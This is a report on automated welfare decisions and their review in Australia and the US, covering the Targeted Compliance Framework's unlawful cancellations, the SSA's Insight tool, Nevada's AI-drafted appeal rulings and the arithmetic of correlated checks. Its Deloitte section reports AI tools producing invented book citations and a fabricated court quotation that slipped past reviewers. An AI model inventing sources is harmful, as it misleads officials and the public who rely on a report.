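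Culture is a weaker explanation for the scale of the harm. When officers did the work, the staff time each case required limited how many people a bad rule could affect. Software removed that limit. By the time the first tribunal members rejected income averaging, DHS had already sent hundreds of thousands of debt notices.

The checks also only partly support the idea that human judgement would have prevented the failure. People assessed the scheme at every stage, and most of those who relied on DHS or DSS for their facts let it continue. By contrast, the DSS lawyers who objected in 2014 could read the proposal itself, and the tribunal members were deciding a particular person's case and had no stake in the savings.

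## An automated penalty system and the review partly written by AI

The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) is the set of rules and software through which Australia penalises unemployed people who miss the tasks they must do in return for benefits. It began on 1 July 2018, while Robodebt was still running. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules and the software, and Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the financial penalties. Between 2022 and 2024 the two agencies unlawfully cancelled the payments of nearly a thousand people. DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system. Deloitte's staff used AI to prepare parts of the report, which cited books that do not exist.

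### How the software moves people towards a penalty

The tasks, called mutual obligations, include agreeing to a job plan, applying for a minimum number of jobs and attending appointments. Most job seekers deal with an employment services provider, an organisation the government contracts to help them find work. The provider also records whether they have met their obligations. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit. The software counts the demerits and moves the person through three zones, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, described in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

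| Zone | How a person enters it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Starts here | No penalty |
| Warning | First demerit | Interview with the provider after three demerits, assessment by Services Australia after five |
| Penalty | Five demerits and a finding that the person can meet the requirements | The first missed task costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third ends the payment |

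After a cancellation, the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The software can also suspend a payment until the person gets back in touch. In the first two zones, the suspension starts only if the person doesn't get in touch or give a valid reason within five business days, but in the Penalty Zone it starts immediately. Suspensions are much more common than cancellations. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), about 641,000 people a month had mutual obligations in the last quarter of 2024, and roughly 195,000 had a payment suspended during the quarter.

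When someone in the Penalty Zone misses a task, an officer at Services Australia investigates whether they had a reasonable excuse. In his second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Ombudsman counted 18,170 alleged failures between April 2022 and July 2024. Officers rejected 27 per cent of these alleged failures after talking to the job seeker. Their most common reasons for doing so were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, for example when someone had turned up on the wrong day. The software had suspended these people's payments before an officer heard their explanation.

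### The change from "must" to "may"

The law originally required Services Australia to cancel a payment after the third failure in the Penalty Zone unless the person had a reasonable excuse. An officer judged the excuse and recorded the result. If the officer rejected the excuse, the software cancelled the payment automatically.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may", so an officer now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. It might not be, for instance, if someone missed a morning appointment but attended later that day. Nobody changed the software to allow for this decision. Recording a rejected excuse still triggered a cancellation, and officers did not consider whether it was the right response.

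The Ombudsman concluded that these 985 cancellations, which affected 964 people, were contrary to law. DEWR stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the provider service.

Robodebt's averaging rule never had a legal basis. The automatic cancellation step in the TCF, by contrast, matched the wording of the law for nearly four years. It then became unlawful without any change to the code, so a programmer who tested the software against its original specification would have found nothing wrong.

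DEWR itself had asked for the amendment. According to the Ombudsman's reconstruction, its policy staff thought the new wording would bring the law into line with existing practice, so they expected no change to the system. They assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers, who had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions, assumed that the policy staff understood it.

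Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021 its staff saw a draft of the bill, asked about the removal of "must" and told DEWR that a meeting was "critically important". DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. The Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia raised further concerns.

Later quality checks also missed the error. DEWR tested new versions of the software against its business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code, but the Ombudsman could not confirm that these tests compared the code with the law. Services Australia had a quality-checking system to find decisions that the legislation did not support, but its staff believed that the automatic cancellations were lawful and so had no reason to flag them. This was a recursive failure because the checkers shared the mistaken belief of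 the people running the system.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on a separate issue. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and waited until July to stop the cancellations. It did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. He thought it was unclear whether DEWR should have acted on the first warning, but he believed the draft advice justified stopping the cancellations well before July.

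The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy in digital employment services. DEWR had a draft, but after the Robodebt royal commission it postponed the rules so that they would be consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. Three years after parliament imposed the requirement, job seekers still did not have these protections. The Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later.

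By 1 December 2025 the agencies had paid $872,964 to 604 of the 964 people, an average of about $1,445. DEWR compensated only those whose payments would have continued if an officer had used the discretion properly. The Ombudsman considered this unfair because people who disagreed with the outcome had to find evidence about events up to three years earlier. Robodebt recipients had faced a similar difficulty when DHS asked them for old payslips.

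### What Deloitte found

DEWR engaged Deloitte in December 2024, for about $440,000, to assess whether the TCF and its software operated in accordance with law and policy. DEWR's staff had already found several other errors in the software. Two of these kept a total of 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. The fix introduced a third error, which led to wrongful penalties for 73 people. A fourth moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them.

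Deloitte's team read policy documents, interviewed staff, studied a sample of cases and examined the code. The work was advisory and did not follow auditing standards, and the team gave no legal opinion on individual decisions.

Deloitte objected to calling the errors "defects" because they came mainly from a poor translation of the program's rules into software, not from technical faults. Its central criticism was a lack of traceability, the ability to trace each rule in the software back to the policy and the section of the Act that authorise it. The documents DEWR supplied listed more than 370 business rules but did not consistently link them to a legal basis, and they mixed rules about job seekers with rules that only kept the software running. Over the years, programmers had fixed some rules directly in the code and made emergency repairs without referring to the original design. Staff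 had to work backwards from the code and the records to find out why the system had penalised someone.

The lack of traceability helps explain why nobody noticed that the software no longer matched the amended law. Deloitte recommended a register linking the system's rules to legislation and policy. With such a register, an official in 2022 could have looked up the amended section and found the automatic cancellation that depended on it.

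Deloitte also received no records showing that officials had personally made the discretionary decisions the law reserved for them. Services Australia officers did question job seekers about their excuses, as the Ombudsman saw in recordings, but they were deciding whether an excuse was reasonable, not whether to cancel a payment.

Another incident showed how little control officials had over the system. People whose payments have been suspended receive a "reconnection requirement", such as attending a new appointment, and lose their payments entirely if they do not meet it within four weeks. In September 2024 DEWR found that the software was starting the four weeks two days too early, and the department's secretary paused these cancellations. The software still cancelled another 45 payments between October and December. These and the earlier 964 account for the more than 1,000 people reported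 in InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*.

Deloitte rated how well the TCF's rules and software followed the law, how well the software performed, and how well DEWR governed the framework. It judged all three "not effective" and said it could not provide assurance that the TCF reliably met its legal and policy objectives.

### The invented references and quotation

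Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, exposed the errors by alerting the media (Fortune, 2025). On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of suspect references, which Tania Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary, forwarded to Deloitte.

The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. An article attributed to another academic, Carolyn Adams, also appeared not to exist. Another reference gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt in 2017. Deloitte had cited Carney's article, which was about the conditions attached to welfare payments, to support a point about software architecture. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government,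 admits using AI in $440k report*, added that the original version contained an invented quotation from the judgment in *Amato*, the 2019 case that ended income averaging.

In a September letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) described two uses of AI. With DEWR's agreement, it had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on DEWR's own cloud service, to help analyse the code. At the end of the project, staff had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI system, to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte's investigation traced the false citations to this second use. According to the letter, staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a letter of apology the following month, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

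DEWR also had opportunities to catch the errors. Deloitte had completed a companion document, the Statement of Assurance, titled *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, in June. One of the invented Crawford books appears in a footnote near its beginning. According to a timetable in emails released by DEWR (2025), the department had until the end of 2 July to comment on the final report, one day after the email that set the deadline.

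Rishniw complained that Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors, when Deloitte had never told DEWR that AI was responsible. She also noted Deloitte's admission that its staff had not followed the firm's policy on telling clients about AI use. She demanded the return of the last instalment of the fee, $97,587.11, or about 22 per cent of the total, and Deloitte repaid it. By December the partner responsible was leaving the firm and the Department of Finance was checking Deloitte's other government work, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that a Canadian news outlet had also found suspected AI errors in a health care report that Deloitte wrote for Newfoundland and Labrador.

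DEWR published a corrected version on 3 October. In the methods section, Deloitte now disclosed that it had used GPT-4o to help assess whether the code could be matched to its requirements. In the correction note, it listed the mistakes but not their cause. A reader could easily conclude that the code-analysis tools had made up the references, although Deloitte had traced the invented references to the formatting work.

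The review of the automated system was drafted partly with AI, and neither the firm nor the department caught the AI's errors before publication. The AI tools produced false citations, which people at both organisations could have found by looking up the sources. The TCF software had a different flaw, which was that it applied an outdated version of the law. The case therefore does not show an AI reviewer repeating the flaw of the system under review.

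### Whether the findings stood

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. It had reviewed both documents again under the direction of its chief risk officer. DEWR also said the substance of the review was unchanged. But Rudge argued, in comments quoted in *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, that the revisions suggested the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

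His objection is serious for the passages on administrative law and regulation, which were supposed to rest on published scholarship. It is weaker against the technical findings, because the evidence for those came from the code, DEWR's documents and interviews with its staff. The invented sources do not establish whether the technical findings, or the code analysis behind them, were accurate. MyAssist also used GPT-4o, among other models, but formatting citations and analysing code are different tasks, and errors in one are weak evidence of the error rate in the other.

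Some of the findings also have support from other sources. The Ombudsman reached his conclusion about the unlawful cancellations through his own investigation and published it two weeks before the false references became public. DEWR had found the main software errors before it hired Deloitte, and it accepted that it had not properly translated the law into the IT system. The Australian Greens attacked the firm's conduct in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* but still relied on the substance of its review. However, the Ombudsman took his comments on the software's instability from Deloitte, so they are not separate confirmation.

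The corrected September version still contained errors unrelated to its references. Deloitte's timeline dated the amending Act to July 2021, but Parliament passed the Act in 2022 and it commenced that April. The timeline also omitted the new discretion, which made the automatic cancellations unlawful. Deloitte calculated monthly averages for demerits and suspensions by dividing three-month totals by four. No public evidence connects these errors to AI. DEWR published another corrected version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

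Deloitte's argument against suspending the whole TCF was also weak. It calculated that known software errors had affected 1,326 people in five years, called this an error rate of less than 0.01 per cent, and concluded that suspension was not justified. But 1,326 is about 0.2 per cent of the 641,000 people with obligations in an average month. The rate falls below 0.01 per cent only if each person is counted again every month for five years, which gives a total of about 38 million. Most of those people were never in the Penalty Zone, so errors there could not have affected them. The calculation also left out the 964 unlawful cancellations and any errors DEWR had not found, and by Deloitte's own account, staff could not reliably trace the system's decisions.

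### The return of the penalties

By March 2025 DEWR had paused four kinds of penalty, including all payment reductions for repeated failures. The Point (2026) reported that in December the government announced $44 million, mainly to pay for human decision-makers but also to fix known problems in the system. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary then set out a staged return to full operation by early 2027 and promised to restart each penalty only once satisfied that the decision-making and the software would comply with the law.

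DEWR says two penalties resumed on 26 October 2026. People can again lose their payments for not meeting a reconnection requirement within four weeks, or have them suspended for refusing suitable work. This first stage did not include the cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful in August 2025.

The Greens opposed the restart in *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026), pointing to the widespread failures described in the Ombudsman's second report. The reconnection cancellations, which the software had timed wrongly and then continued after the pause, had a particularly poor record. The Ombudsman also noted wider concerns about these cancellations, citing a Guardian report of an analysis that put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments above 300,000. He had not investigated that figure.

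The secretary's decision to resume implies that DEWR considers these two parts of the system lawful. Earlier repairs are a reason to ask for evidence, because the 2023 repair created a new error and many of the staff Deloitte interviewed were not confident that DEWR had found every flaw. DEWR's monitoring also had gaps. It first told the Ombudsman that it had an app to alert staff to suspicious patterns in providers' decisions, such as a sudden rise in demerits, but later said the app was unfinished.

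## How governments use software to review decisions

The monitoring app that DEWR left unfinished is an example of automated review, which means using software to check, select, re-decide or report on decisions already made. Agencies in Australia and the United States use such software at several stages between a first decision and a final appeal.

| Type of review | What the software receives | What it produces | Who decides |
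|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging errors | The text of a decision and data about the case | A list of possible mistakes | The officer or judge who reads the list |
| Selecting cases | Data about many cases | A ranking, or a batch of similar cases | The officer who handles each case |
| Drafting appeal decisions | The hearing record, documents, the law and past appeals | A draft ruling | The official who signs it |
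| Recalculating a result | Corrected information about one person | A new result from the same formula | An officer, who may have to accept the result |

### Flagging likely errors

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to people who cannot work. A claimant who disagrees with its first decision can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then for review by the agency's Appeals Council. At the end of the 2016 financial year, 1.12 million cases were waiting for a hearing. Staff in the office that supports the Appeals Council developed a program called Insight to find mistakes in the judges' decisions. Analysts there began using it in 2017, and the agency later gave it to the staff who draft decisions for the judges.

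*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how Insight works. Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the text of a decision and retrieves data about the claimant from the agency's case system. It then uses fixed rules and machine learning to look for about 30 kinds of problem. For example, if a judge has cited a rule for people of a certain age, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth against it. The user sees a list of possible errors with links to the relevant policies, but no recommended outcome.

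These inputs limit what the program can find. A decision may be consistent and cite the right policies even if the judge misread a medical report. Glaze and colleagues accept that tools like Insight would need the same information as people to be as accurate.

The flags also depend on the agency's understanding of its own rules. The SSA's policy office had never reviewed the flags, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). A similar program built to follow DHS's 2016 instructions would not have flagged a debt calculated by averaging, because the instructions called for averaging.

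The most detailed figures on Insight come from an SSA study of about 50,000 cases, covering the first five months in which all appeals analysts could use it. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not, and took 4.7 fewer days. Senior adjudicators returned 12.6 per cent of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5 per cent of non-users' cases.

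These differences are large, but the software may not explain all of them. Analysts chose whether to use Insight, and the more careful ones may have been more willing to try it. The cases may also have differed, because Insight did not work on partly favourable decisions or dismissals at the time. Adjudicators used Insight about a quarter of the time, so their judgement of the analysts' work was not always an independent check.

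In a second study, the SSA examined two of the flags and found that more than 86 per cent of the alerts were correct. This figure measures false alarms but does not show how many errors Insight missed, and one employee told the auditors about a decision in which it had missed several. Of the 274 users who answered the auditors' survey, 203 found the flags useful, but 71 commented that they were inaccurate or needed improvement.

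The SSA wanted staff at the hearing offices to correct drafts before judges issued them, so that the Appeals Council would send fewer cases back. It did not compare decisions written with and without Insight, or track whether fewer cases came back, so the auditors could not tell whether the software had helped. The SSA had predicted a decrease in returned cases, but in February 2019 it told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee one.

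The SSA agreed to develop better measures. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy as limited. The federal data catalogue's entry for *INSIGHT* was last updated in March 2025. According to TMF's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, the SSA has also obtained federal money to improve other claims-processing software, including a tool for analysing medical language.

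### Selecting cases for attention

An agency that cannot afford to have people review every decision must choose which ones to review. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, compared the main ways of choosing in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021). A random sample is efficient for a large agency, but reviewers may spend much of their time on sound decisions. Choosing cases with particular features helps reviewers study known problems but may lead them to miss others. ACUS recommended combining several methods and using AI to support reviewers' judgement, not replace it.

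DHS selected cases this way before Robodebt, ranking data-matching discrepancies by risk. Machine learning can make the ranking more elaborate. In one of two SSA experiments that Glaze and colleagues describe, software sorted waiting appeals into small batches with similar features, so that staff could research shared legal questions once. This appeared to save time and reduce rework, though the trial was short.

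In the other experiment, a naive Bayes classifier estimated each claimant's chance of an award from data already in the case system. This type of statistical model starts from how common awards are and adjusts the estimate for each feature of the case, treating the features as unrelated. It predicted awards in 10 per cent of cases, while the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3 per cent. If that average applied to these cases, at least seven in ten of the predicted awards were wrong.

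The SSA limited the damage such errors could do. It used the predictions only to decide which cases to handle first, and it did not show them to adjudicators. A mistaken prediction could change a claimant's place in the queue but was unlikely to change the decision. The errors would matter more if an agency used the ranking to decide which complaints to investigate at all, because nobody would look at the complaints ranked too low.

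Services Australia has described how it might use machine learning in its fraud and debt work, but these uses were a "long, long way" from ready for live use, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*. Pressure to sort cases by software is likely to grow. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

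A ranking learned from old complaints may give a low score to a new kind of error. Agencies can reduce this risk by also reviewing a random sample. If an error affects 1 per cent of decisions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. Robodebt's central error, income averaging, was so common that a random sample of ten debts would have included about seven examples. But a reviewer who accepted averaging as government policy would have approved all seven.

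### Drafting decisions on appeal

Nevada's employment agency has adopted an AI tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed much of the state's hospitality industry in 2020, weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that the agency still had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals four years later. State officials approved a contract with Google in August 2024.

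A referee employed by the state still holds the hearing, where each side presents evidence and testimony. The AI tool then reviews the hearing record and documents, checks the relevant law and writes a ruling for the referee to approve. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen collection of documents and passes relevant material to a general-purpose language model. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits*, Nevada's collection consists of state unemployment law and previous appeals.

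Because there is a new hearing, the draft can reflect evidence that the first decision-maker never saw. But a mistake repeated in previous appeals may reappear in the drafts. The agency tested the tool on old cases and found that it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

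The contract required a success rate of 90 per cent, meaning that state workers considered nine out of ten decisions correct. The state wanted a slightly higher rate in practice. At 90 per cent, 10,000 appeals would produce 1,000 wrong drafts for referees to catch. The test treats the workers' opinion as the right answer, so it cannot reveal mistakes they would have made too.

Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it. Human review can then add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes, so a simple appeal could take longer than before. Officials had told Route Fifty that the process was four times quicker. On these figures, that would be true only of appeals that used to take at least an hour, or at least two hours and 20 minutes if the review took the full 30 minutes.

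Several critics doubted the review would be thorough. Skip Daly, a state senator, expected referees to become comfortable relying on the tool. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, thought the Google platform was secure but worried that reviewers would trust the AI too much and that it might invent information. Deloitte's report on the TCF shows that invented information can get past people who are supposed to check for it. Another senator, Dina Neal, objected that the state did not ask claimants for their consent.

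Accuracy problems delayed the project, and in 2026 the agency was still planning to start using the tool "in the coming weeks". *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, reports that the agency now uses it and criticizes the lack of an opt-out for claimants. The pandemic backlog that first justified the $2.6 million project had subsided by the time the tool was introduced. The figures on speed and accuracy all predate its introduction, so they do not show how often referees now correct its drafts.

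### Sending a case back through the same tool

Australia's aged-care system can send a disputed decision back to the formula that produced it. Under Support at Home, a program that pays for care in older people's homes, a trained assessor records a person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing support. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reports that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says the algorithm is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence.

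Assessors have not been able to override the tool's result since 1 November 2025. A staff guide from May 2025 still stated that they could adjust it. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had already decided by then to remove this power, according to Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Senator David Pocock asked them what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool and it did not take their qualitative observations into account.

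Legally, a person still makes the decision. According to an internal summary in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a delegate decides the funding level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, but must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. In practice, the delegate works from the information in the Integrated Assessment Tool.

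The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). This is accurate in that the algorithm cannot run without the assessor's answers, but critics object that experienced assessors have no power to change a result they believe is wrong.

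The department has since let assessors reopen and amend assessments. Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes experts who call this a "workaround" and reports that some people had received classifications below their existing level of support. The new function can correct factual mistakes. For instance, if an assessor forgot to record that a woman cannot wash without help, changing the answer may raise her funding. But if all the answers are right and the formula gives too little weight to her combination of problems, the formula will produce the same result.

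Robodebt had the same limitation, because correcting an employer's annual figure did not by itself stop the software from averaging it. An editing function may even hide a faulty formula, because assessors who know which answers lead to more funding could adjust those answers to reach a fair result. The formula would then appear to work well in the department's records.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. The rise suggests that many people are dissatisfied, but it does not show how often decisions are wrong. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes people in their nineties who were told they could wait a year for care, and a 91-year-old man who died during a ten-month wait. HelloCare also reports that even the tool's designers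 have called some outcomes wrong.

A tribunal may face the same restriction as the assessors, because in a merits review it normally applies the same law as the original decision-maker. It could find that an assessor had recorded the wrong facts, but if the rules dictate how those facts determine the funding level, it would probably have to accept the formula too. A court could consider whether the rules were valid. In June, HelloCare (2026) reported that the opposition had proposed a more direct remedy, a bill to restore assessors' power to override.

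### The disability insurance law

In August 2026, parliament expanded what software can be used for in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. The Senate passed the amending bill on 18 August, and it became law on 20 August. The automation provisions were due to start seven days later, according to People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next*.

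According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (July 2026), the chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) may arrange in writing for software to take action under listed sections of the Act, including paying or rejecting claims. The minister can add more sections through an instrument that parliament may disallow. The software may make all or part of a decision, and the law treats the result as the chief executive's own.

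Some of these decisions call for judgement. Before software can make them, the chief executive must issue a standard operating procedure, which works as a decision tree. It sets out objective circumstances in which the answer is always yes and others in which it is always no, and a person decides every other case. The department's example is a claim for cheap equipment that appears on an approved list and fits the claimant's existing plan. The software would repeat any error in the procedure in every matching case.

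NDIA staff have more power to correct automated decisions than aged care staff do. The chief executive can replace an automated decision that is not "correct or preferable", and can backdate the new decision to the day of the old one. The NDIA must also tell people when software made a decision that requires a notice. Its annual report must cover the decisions it replaced, but this will show only the errors the agency found.

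If the law allows merits review of a decision made by a person, it allows the same review when software makes the decision. The NDIA's *Reviewing our decisions* (2026) explains that the person affected first asks for an internal review and can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, the successor to the tribunal that heard Robodebt cases. The tribunal should then be able to replace the decision. The amendments do not create merits review for decisions that had none before. A person who disputes one of these decisions can complain to the agency, whose chief executive may replace it, or ask a court to rule on whether it was lawful.

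Plan Partners, a company that manages NDIS participants' funds, says in *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* that the Senate added a guarantee of human review for automated decisions. The government's summary of the Senate amendments, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no such change. The Senate did add some protections that Robodebt lacked. The NDIA must explain why a debt exists and give the participant 28 days to respond before it decides whether to recover the money. If the NDIA takes more than 90 days to answer a request to reassess someone's plan, the law treats the request as refused, and the person can seek a review. Under Robodebt, DHS could keep people from the tribunal by delaying a formal decision.

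The government and its critics describe the scope of the law differently. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) refers to "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims and payments. It also notes that the NDIA must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, told a Senate committee that the bill would allow a broad range of actions to be automated, including many types of decision. The institute's description is closer to the text, because the law covers discretionary decisions and lets the minister extend the list.

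The bill's automation provisions preserve existing review rights, contrary to Weisenberger's claim in *Robodebt encore?* (2026) that the bill "removes the right of appeal". Andrew Wilkie, the member of parliament who had raised early concerns about Robodebt, made a narrower objection after news in December 2025 that software would largely produce NDIS plans. In *A statement on NDIS plan automation* (2025), he feared that the software would not properly consider complex circumstances and medical evidence, and pointed out that the royal commission had called for more oversight of automated decisions.

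His concern may apply most to software that leaves the final decision to a person. The department says software needs no authority under the new provisions if it only helps an officer, for example by calculating an amount or recommending an outcome. New planning arrangements begin in April 2027. If a program calculated a support budget for an officer to approve, the NDIA might not need to treat it as automation, even if officers almost always approved the figure.

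### The case for automated review

The best argument for automated review is that appeals leave most errors uncorrected. Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray made this argument in a 2021 report on quality assurance for ACUS and summarised it in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022). Ray had been a senior official in the SSA office that developed Insight. If an agency makes the same mistake in many cases, appeals by individual claimants will correct only a few of them, as happened with Robodebt. The three argue that AI could let an agency examine all its decisions continuously, while its staff could check only a small sample.

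Software could allow agencies to check many more decisions. In 2014 and 2015, before paying claimants, SSA staff reviewed the quality of 1.6 per cent of the hearing decisions that granted benefits. By late 2018, the agency required its decision writers to run Insight on every fully favourable decision, with a few exceptions such as paper files. The number of decisions checked is a poor measure of how many wrong decisions the agency corrected.

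Software can also apply one standard to every case. This would be valuable at the SSA, where researchers since the 1970s have found wide differences between judges that seem to reflect subjective factors. Insight checks every decision for the same problems, whichever judge wrote it. But the SSA's studies measured the analysts' work and did not test whether similar claimants became more likely to get the same result. A shared standard also helps only if it is correct, as Robodebt's uniform use of averaging showed.

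By the time of the 2019 audit, the SSA had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight and had not estimated what it would cost to maintain. Using software to check one more decision probably costs very little, but someone must still read the flags and act on them. In the auditors' survey, 75 appeals staff said Insight made them faster and 15 said it made them slower. Among hearing staff, seven said it made them faster and 16 said it made them slower, perhaps because the feedback often arrived after they had finished a draft, so they had to rewrite part of it.

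Some critics of particular systems accept the general argument for automation. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in 2026 to impose safeguards on automated decisions across the federal government. She also said that automation could handle routine, rule-based decisions faster and more consistently than people alone, and give public servants more time for complex cases (Wright, 2026, *No more Robodebt*).

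Finding patterns is the benefit most relevant to Robodebt. The SSA recorded why the Appeals Council and federal courts sent cases back, and displayed the reasons on colour-coded charts. The charts showed staff which policies caused the most mistakes, so they could give judges extra training and rewrite unclear guidance. Glaze and colleagues, who include Ray, credit this work with making decisions more consistent. The appeals office's output also rose, from 94 cases per staff member in 2009 to 161 in 2017. But the office introduced productivity targets and better training in the same period, so it is unclear how much the data analysis contributed to the increase.

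A similar analysis of tribunal rulings might have exposed Robodebt's flaw much earlier. Software that recorded the grounds of each unpublished first-tier ruling would have shown the same objection to averaging recurring from 2017. The results would have made a difference only if they had reached someone other than the officials who were avoiding an appeal.

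## Why a second automated check can miss the same errors

Software checks decisions so cheaply that an agency can afford to have a second program check the first. The second program helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. In a recursive failure, both programs miss the same errors, so the second approves the same wrong decisions, and officials may trust those decisions more because they have passed two checks.

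### The arithmetic of two checks

Take a decision that is wrong. Let *a* be the probability that one check misses the error and *b* the probability that another check misses it. If the checks are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, and the probability that both miss the error is

*ab*.

Two independent checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a hundred.

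If the checks share a flaw, their misses tend to coincide. The correlation *r* measures how strongly. To calculate it, subtract *ab* from the actual probability that both checks miss, then divide the result by √(*a*(1 − *a*)) × √(*b*(1 − *b*)). Here 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* are the probabilities that each check catches the error, and the two square roots are standard deviations, which measure how much each check's result varies from one error to the next. Rearranging this definition gives the probability that both checks miss:

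*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

When *r* is 0, only *ab* remains. If two checks each miss one error in ten and always miss the same ones, *r* is 1 and the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.1, so the second check catches nothing the first missed. With the same miss rates and an *r* of 0.5, the result is 0.055, more than five times the 0.01 for independent checks. The correlation can also be slightly negative if one check is especially good at catching what the other misses, and such a pair lets fewer errors through than independent checks would.

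Suppose an agency makes a million decisions, of which 50,000 are wrong. An automated reviewer that misses 10 per cent of errors leaves 5,000, and a second, independent reviewer with the same miss rate leaves 500. But if 30,000 of the original errors come from a mistaken rule that both reviewers also apply, neither will catch those. The first reviewer reduces the other 20,000 errors to 2,000, and the second reduces them to 200, so 32,000 errors remain after one review and 30,200 after two.

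| Automated reviews | Errors left if the reviewers are independent | Errors left if the reviewers share the mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| One | 5,000 | 32,000 |
| Two | 500 | 30,200 |
| Three | 50 | 30,020 |

At least 30,000 errors will remain however many similar reviewers the agency adds. Each reviewer misses 64 per cent of the errors and both miss the same 60.4 per cent, so *r* in the formula is about 0.84. An official who knew the 64 per cent figure but assumed that the reviewers were independent would expect 20,480 errors to remain after two reviews.

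The agency would probably not know the miss rate, only how many errors each review had found: 18,000, then 1,800, then 180. Because the number falls tenfold each time, just as it would with independent reviewers, it would look as if hardly any errors were left. Suppose officials believed that 5 per cent of decisions started out wrong, that each reviewer independently missed a tenth of the errors, and that neither ever objected to a correct decision. They would calculate that a decision approved by both reviewers had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being wrong, when the real chance would be about 1 in 32.

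### How reviewers come to share a flaw

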